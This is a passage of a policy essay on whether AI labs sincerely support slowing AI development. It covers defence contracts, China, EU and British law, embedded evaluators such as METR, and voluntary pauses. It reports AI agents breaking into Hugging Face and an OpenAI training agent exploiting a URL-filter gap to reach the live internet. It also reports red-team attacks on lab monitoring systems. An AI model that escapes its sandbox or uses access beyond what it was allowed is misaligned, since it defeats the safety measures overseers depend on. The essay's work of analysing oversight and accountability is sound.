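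Legg also disputed Brockman's announcement that the world was now in the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Huang's similar claim, which was based on Astra. He said Astra didn't seem to meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He gave a 50% chance of a minimal form of AGI by 2028. The suspicion that warnings about AI's danger are really boasts about its power has some basis in statements like Brockman's, but it fits Legg poorly, since he was saying that Astra was less impressive than its maker claimed.

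By October Hassabis expected AGI within two or three years. 程 notes that Hassabis used to say five to ten years, and at the start of 2026 said three to five. In the same October interview he warned against premature regulation, although a shorter forecast would normally strengthen the case for acting early, because it leaves less time to correct a mistake in either direction. He also thought that curing serious diseases would do the most to calm the public.

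The rivals could have taken over Anthropic's work and still been sincere in their agreement, since a company that wanted every lab to slow down could still take on work that a competitor had lost. But it counts against them that all three accepted versions of the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic had rejected at some risk to itself, though OpenAI negotiated limits of its own.

### China: sincere, containment or irrelevant?

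Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States denies it advanced chips. Stan reported that Beijing called the plan a Cold War script. It is natural for Beijing to read the plan as containment, since Amodei says openly that he wants democracies to stay ahead, and his company has built models for American intelligence agencies. A Chinese official could believe that Amodei fears AI and still think his plan would keep China weaker.

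Some Chinese news coverage was much friendlier. *AI三大死敌罕见联手* (2026), from the financial news service 华尔街见闻, presents the replies of Altman and Musk as a rare truce between sworn enemies. It relays Amodei's personal reasons for wanting AI's benefits, including his father's death from a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and describes how more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face break-in. A reader would probably conclude that American executives were frightened. Berkowitz wrote at the time that "no one in China" was having a similar moment of alarm. That may be true of Chinese labs, but it is too sweeping, because the Chinese press was reporting the American alarm in detail.

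The labs' sincerity may matter less to Beijing than the terms of a deal, because governments bargain over what they stand to gain and lose. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to secure a mutual deal.

A threat works only if the other side can avoid it by agreeing, so export controls can't win China's cooperation if China would face them anyway. As an invented example, suppose that without export controls, racing is worth 5 to China and pacing is worth 4, and that the controls reduce each value by 2. If Washington keeps the controls whatever China does, China gets 3 by racing and 2 by pacing, so it races. If Washington would lift them in exchange for pacing, China gets 4 by pacing and 3 by racing, so it has a reason to agree.

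Amodei has a serious reply, which is that a government can reimpose a tariff if the other side cheats, but it can't take back chips it has already let China buy. If China bought enough of them and then broke the deal, the American lead would be gone. A trade of this kind therefore needs good verification first, which nobody has yet. Until then, labs that support both pacing and export controls can be entirely sincere and still have nothing to offer that China would want.

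The two governments have talked anyway. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help both sides quickly tell an accident from an attack if one country's AI agents got loose on the other's networks. It doesn't slow AI development or require either government to trust Amodei.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Such an agreement would have been close to one of Anthropic's two limits,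 which the Pentagon had refused all winter to write into a contract.

### Britain and the European Union

European law does little to regulate a lab in a dual role. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). A European lab that refused a military use could rely only on its contract, with no regulator to appeal to.

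Constantin's conclusion that Europe "cannot have this argument at all" is a little strong, because a lab could still go to court over a contract, as Anthropic did over its designation. The exemption is also limited by the word "exclusively", so the Act still covers the civilian uses of a model that a company sells to both the public and an army. But the exemption does leave the most contested customers out of the EU's rules for frontier models.

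On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said the proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Labs' military sales aren't on that list, but independent checks are close to what Amodei has asked for.

### Did defence work change whom they believed?

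The Free Beacon's editorial comes closest to connecting Amodei's call for a slowdown with Anthropic's military work. It introduces the call by recalling his "showdown" with the Pentagon over who decides how the military uses AI, and points out that the Pentagon was paying Anthropic at the time. It calls him a phony and repeats a comparison with Oppenheimer, whom Truman called a "crybaby scientist" after Oppenheimer said he had blood on his hands. The editorial objects to Amodei selling to the military and then wanting a say in how it used the product, but it doesn't argue that the sales make his warning less credible. Its objection wouldn't apply to a lab that sold its models without conditions.

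The editorial also wrongly describes Amodei's plan as giving up the American edge over China. He proposed slowing down by no more than that edge. Critics already angry about the Pentagon dispute may have read him less carefully, though this is a guess.

A lab could be a supply chain risk to the Pentagon and an acceptable partner to other departments at the same time. In September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Anthropic was back on good terms with the administration after a "kerfuffle". Michael replied that he was glad the company had fixed its issues "with the rest of the government", but that the Pentagon's needs were different.

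The White House signing allows a rough comparison between labs in good standing with the Pentagon and one that was not. OpenAI, Google and xAI were current suppliers, while the Pentagon had nearly finished removing Anthropic. All four signed the same Accord, which set no limit on the pace of development. If loyal service had earned the other three a more sympathetic hearing on pacing, the Accord was an obvious place for it to show. But they may not have asked for a limit. Musk and Altman had both gone quiet about pacing by then, and only Anthropic's executive was still telling reporters that the agreement was just a start.

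## What could a lab do that outsiders can check?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken steps on the pace of AI beyond signing the White House Accord. Each has given up some time or some privacy, and outsiders can check part of what they did. The checks are much weaker when the customer is an army or an intelligence agency.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging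 Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can make METR remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. METR may disclose that Anthropic had something removed and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

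*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic won't be able to silence the evaluators. That is true of their conclusions, but Anthropic can still withhold evidence, and it removed most of what METR found informative in its November study of research speed. METR faced fewer restrictions in a pilot it ran in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the labs might misbehave, which is less useful to a competitor than knowing how a lab speeds up its research. But a pacing agreement would have to measure research speed, and that is where the public sees the least evidence.

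Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

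Gyges is right about authority, but the complaint about independence is weaker, because METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic. In March a METR employee reported finding several new vulnerabilities after three weeks of attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to METR's list of updates. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR wrote that the company had plausibly crossed one of its own warning thresholds. By admitting evaluators, Anthropic therefore gave up some control over its reputation, though it spent little money and lost no time.

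Evaluators also need something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing verification too early, because labs rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. A promise with a date or a number is much easier to check than the "adequate time" for safety work that Amodei asked for in September, which no evaluator can measure.

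### A speed limit of 14 days

On 30 November Amodei made some promises of that sort. His second essay on pacing proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five principles:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
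- compulsory testing by the government or licensed testers, with the power to block both releases and internal training
- embedded evaluators in every frontier lab
- a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one
- capability thresholds that block the training or deployment of a model without matching gains in safety and security

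The principles are stricter than Anthropic's June framework, which would have let the government block a model's deployment. Blocking internal training, the waiting period and the thresholds would all directly affect the pace of AI development.

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the waiting period on its own. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it immediately. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer extremely small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off.

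On that assumption, waits of 14 days per generation add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because the previous model can keep doing research while the new one waits. So the proposed law might slow AI noticeably, while Anthropic's voluntary version is closer to a trial run. A company can also avoid the wait by deciding that training hasn't finished, or by making many small improvements, none of which "advances the frontier".

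Anthropic gave up more with its other steps. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to work on alignment and on protecting the model's weights, the files that make up the trained model. He said six weeks was a lot in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

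The pretraining delay is the clearest case of Anthropic slowing itself down. It is hard to say how much the company gave up, since better security for the weights may have been worth six weeks anyway. Mowshowitz similarly says of the company's general record that circumstances the public can't see sometimes force its decisions. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which makes the delay look less like a sacrifice. Amodei also calls the steps experiments, so Anthropic can drop them without breaking a promise.

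METR finished its work on research speed a month before the announcement, so its findings don't confirm any of this, but evaluators inside the company could confirm it fairly easily. They would need the date pretraining starts, the computing logs showing which model worked on which research job, and a list of who moved to which team.

### OpenAI's pauses

According to Axios, on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing this kind of training after the summer's incidents.

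OpenAI stopped much more in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web, with no access to the real internet. It found a gap in the filter that controls which web addresses a machine can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and attacked the system itself to look for others.

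OpenAI resumed AI training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training.

OpenAI slowed its most advanced work by up to 11 days, but outsiders mostly have to rely on its own account of the dates. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for spotting misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This was a useful check on OpenAI's monitoring, but it didn't test whether the pause happened.

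The pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a binding slowdown, because any company whose safety case has just failed has good commercial reasons to stop and fix it. But it does show that a leading lab can halt its most advanced work without waiting for its rivals, so a lab can now plausibly claim only that it can't slow down alone for long.

### Do the checks reach military customers?

No lab has publicly committed to letting embedded evaluators into classified deployments. Such a commitment from Anthropic might achieve little, because evaluators would see only what employees see, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude. OpenAI is better placed because it runs its own blocking software for the Pentagon. An evaluator with a clearance could in principle study what that software blocked, if the Pentagon allowed it.

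Testing a model before delivery has limits. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that testing a model by itself may miss the effect of the software around it, and that good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A military customer might use the model within Maven, which no evaluator at a lab can see in operation.

Training is easier to cover because it happens on the lab's side. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as all its other models. The METR team could check whether that is still true. Claude Gov probably starts from the same pretrained model as the commercial versions. If so, delaying pretraining also delays the government's models.

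Anthropic's other voluntary steps have little effect on defence customers. The 14-day wait restricts only research on future models, so the company could give a new model to an intelligence agency on the first day. The pause on releases covers only "general" release, and in April Anthropic gave Mythos to government partners without releasing it generally. OpenAI's September pause would have interrupted a military service only if the Pentagon was already using one of the models it covered.

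A law could go further. Anthropic's June framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Because those thresholds depend on the model and the company, they would cover a version tuned for intelligence agencies but not a model that a government laboratory trained itself. Amodei based his June proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, but the armed services certify their own aircraft, and the Pentagon would probably want the same arrangement for AI.

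Article 2 of the EU's AI Act already exempts purely military systems, "with or without modification". As Constantin points out, the exemption applies whoever carries out the work, so a private lab benefits as much as a defence ministry. Legislators explained in the preamble that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. But the exemption mentions only systems, and the Act puts separate duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models. A lab that offers its main model to the European public therefore can't escape those duties by selling it to an army too. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model built only for an army.

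The legislators' reasons make sense for a product safety law, but the same exclusion would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. Suppose a law held commercial models a year behind what the labs could build, but exempted military models. The Pentagon would keep paying for the newest model, and the labs would keep training it and have it ready to sell to everyone else when the year was up. A lab might also label its next big training run as defence work. China would still face the American systems it fears most and would have no reason to slow its own. Exempting military use of a model would do far less damage than exempting its training.

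### Promises a lab could still make

Publishing the terms of defence contracts would show what a lab forbids, who interprets the limits, and whether the lab can leave. Outsiders currently learn these terms by luck or through lawsuits. Biddle had to sue for the 2025 agreements, and OpenAI has released only excerpts of its later one. A lab can choose flattering excerpts or amend the contract after publishing it, and it can't publish the government's secret legal opinions about what counts as lawful. But it could publish a standard clause on permitted uses and report every quarter how many of its government contracts depart from that clause. That number would reveal very little about any operation.

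One lab can insist on a contract clause by itself without much legal risk. If several labs agreed to refuse sales without the same clause, they might break antitrust law, even with good intentions. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly stopped defending poor clients until the city raised their fees. In 1978 it rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Both cases were about prices, so a shared limit on surveillance might survive, but the labs would be wise to get the government's approval first. That approval is unlikely, because the government is the customer they would be refusing.

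Companies must already report what they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they lobbied on, but they don't have to reveal which side they took. A lab could promise to publish every draft and amendment it sends to legislators. Neither secrecy nor competition law is much of an obstacle, since few AI bills are classified and American courts have let competitors lobby together since 1961. The lab could get around the promise by letting a trade association or a friendly political group do the lobbying, so it would also have to disclose what it pays them and what they ask for.

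Anthropic's record shows why access to a lab's draft legislation matters, because outsiders could see the company move back and forth on overriding state law only after somebody leaked its draft bill. In June the company opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as its own framework. That condition is hard to reconcile with the leaked draft. In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from being sued. His position on lawsuits answers part of David Sacks's complaint that labs want an approval process to replace liability.

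A lab's support for a rule that would bind the lab itself is the most informative promise it can make, but also the easiest to fake. A lab can support a bill in public while asking for a definition of "significantly more capable" that none of its own models will meet. Steady support would be hard to fake if it were for a particular bill with a 60-day wait, no exemption for training defence models, and enough votes to pass.

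Reporting defence revenue would show whether a lab is coming to depend on the military. Anthropic now has to publish accounts, but American accounting rules require a company to disclose a customer only if it accounts for at least 10% of revenue, and they treat the whole federal government as one customer. Anthropic's government work would have been about 1% of its revenue. OpenAI is still private and publishes no such accounts. Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a yearly total, since the US government publishes the total of its own intelligence budget. The figure could still understate how much government work a lab does, because sales through Palantir or a cloud company may not appear as defence revenue, and a lab may charge very little, as when Anthropic offered Claude to the government for $1.

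Finally, a lab could commit itself by announcing in advance what would make it withdraw from a contract. The usual condition would be a breach of its use limits. A lab that was serious about pacing could also say it would stop supplying new models if the government exempted defence models from a slowdown. No lab has offered this, and it would connect defence work to pacing more directly than anything the labs have done. Vague conditions are worthless if the lab alone decides when they apply, so somebody else should decide. Secrecy is a serious problem because evidence of a breach would usually be classified. Under the June presidential memo, a lab can't simply switch a model off, so the realistic threat is to withhold the next version, which works only if the lab is hard to replace.

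### Following one classified contract

Suppose a lab signs a two-year, $150 million contract to supply its newest model to an intelligence agency, which will run it on its own classified network. The lab's engineers tune the model to refuse fewer requests. The contract forbids bulk analysis of Americans' data, and the lab has promised publicly to withhold new versions if a customer breaks that limit. The lab also has embedded evaluators, observes a 14-day wait, and keeps every disclosure promise described above.

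| The lab's claim | What the public can check | What an embedded evaluator can check | What stays hidden from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract contains our usual limits | The standard clause, and the number of contracts that depart from it | The signed contract, with a clearance | Secret legal opinions on what the clause means |
| Defence is a small part of our business | The yearly total | Most individual payments | Some sales through other contractors |
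| The tuned model passed our safety tests | The evaluator's published summary | Results before and after tuning | How the model behaves inside the agency's software |
| The new model did no capability research for 14 days | The evaluator's word | Computing logs | What the agency did with the model in those 14 days |
| The agency has respected the limits | Nothing | Nothing, because the lab gets no logs | Every search the agency runs |

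The contract brings in $75 million a year. If the lab's defence revenue rises from $225 million to $300 million, the public learns that the work has grown by a third, but can't tell whether the lab has one new customer or five.

The evaluator can learn more by comparing the tuned model with the ordinary one. Suppose the ordinary model refuses 600 of 1,000 borderline requests and the one tuned for the agency refuses 150. The evaluator can publish the drop in the refusal rate from 60% to 15% without revealing the requests. Readers would then know that the agency got a much more compliant model, but not whether it needed one.

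In the eighth month, an analyst uses the model to search purchased location records covering millions of Americans. The agency's lawyers have decided that searching data the agency bought isn't "bulk analysis". Neither the lab nor its evaluators see the search. The lab can honestly say it knows of no breach, and everything it has published is still accurate.

Suppose an engineer with a clearance finds out and tells the lab's leaders. They keep their promise and withhold the next version, and the agency lets the contract run out. The lab's defence revenue falls back to $225 million. The public can't tell this from a contract that simply ended, because the lab may not be allowed to explain, as Joseph Rotblat wasn't when he left the atomic bomb project.

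Only someone on the government's side could close that gap. The agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could examine the logs every year and publish one sentence saying whether the agency had respected the contract's limits under both the lab's and the agency's interpretations. Congress's intelligence committees could demand the same review. A lab can't order one, but it can ask for one during contract negotiations, and publishing the standard clause would let outsiders check whether it had asked.
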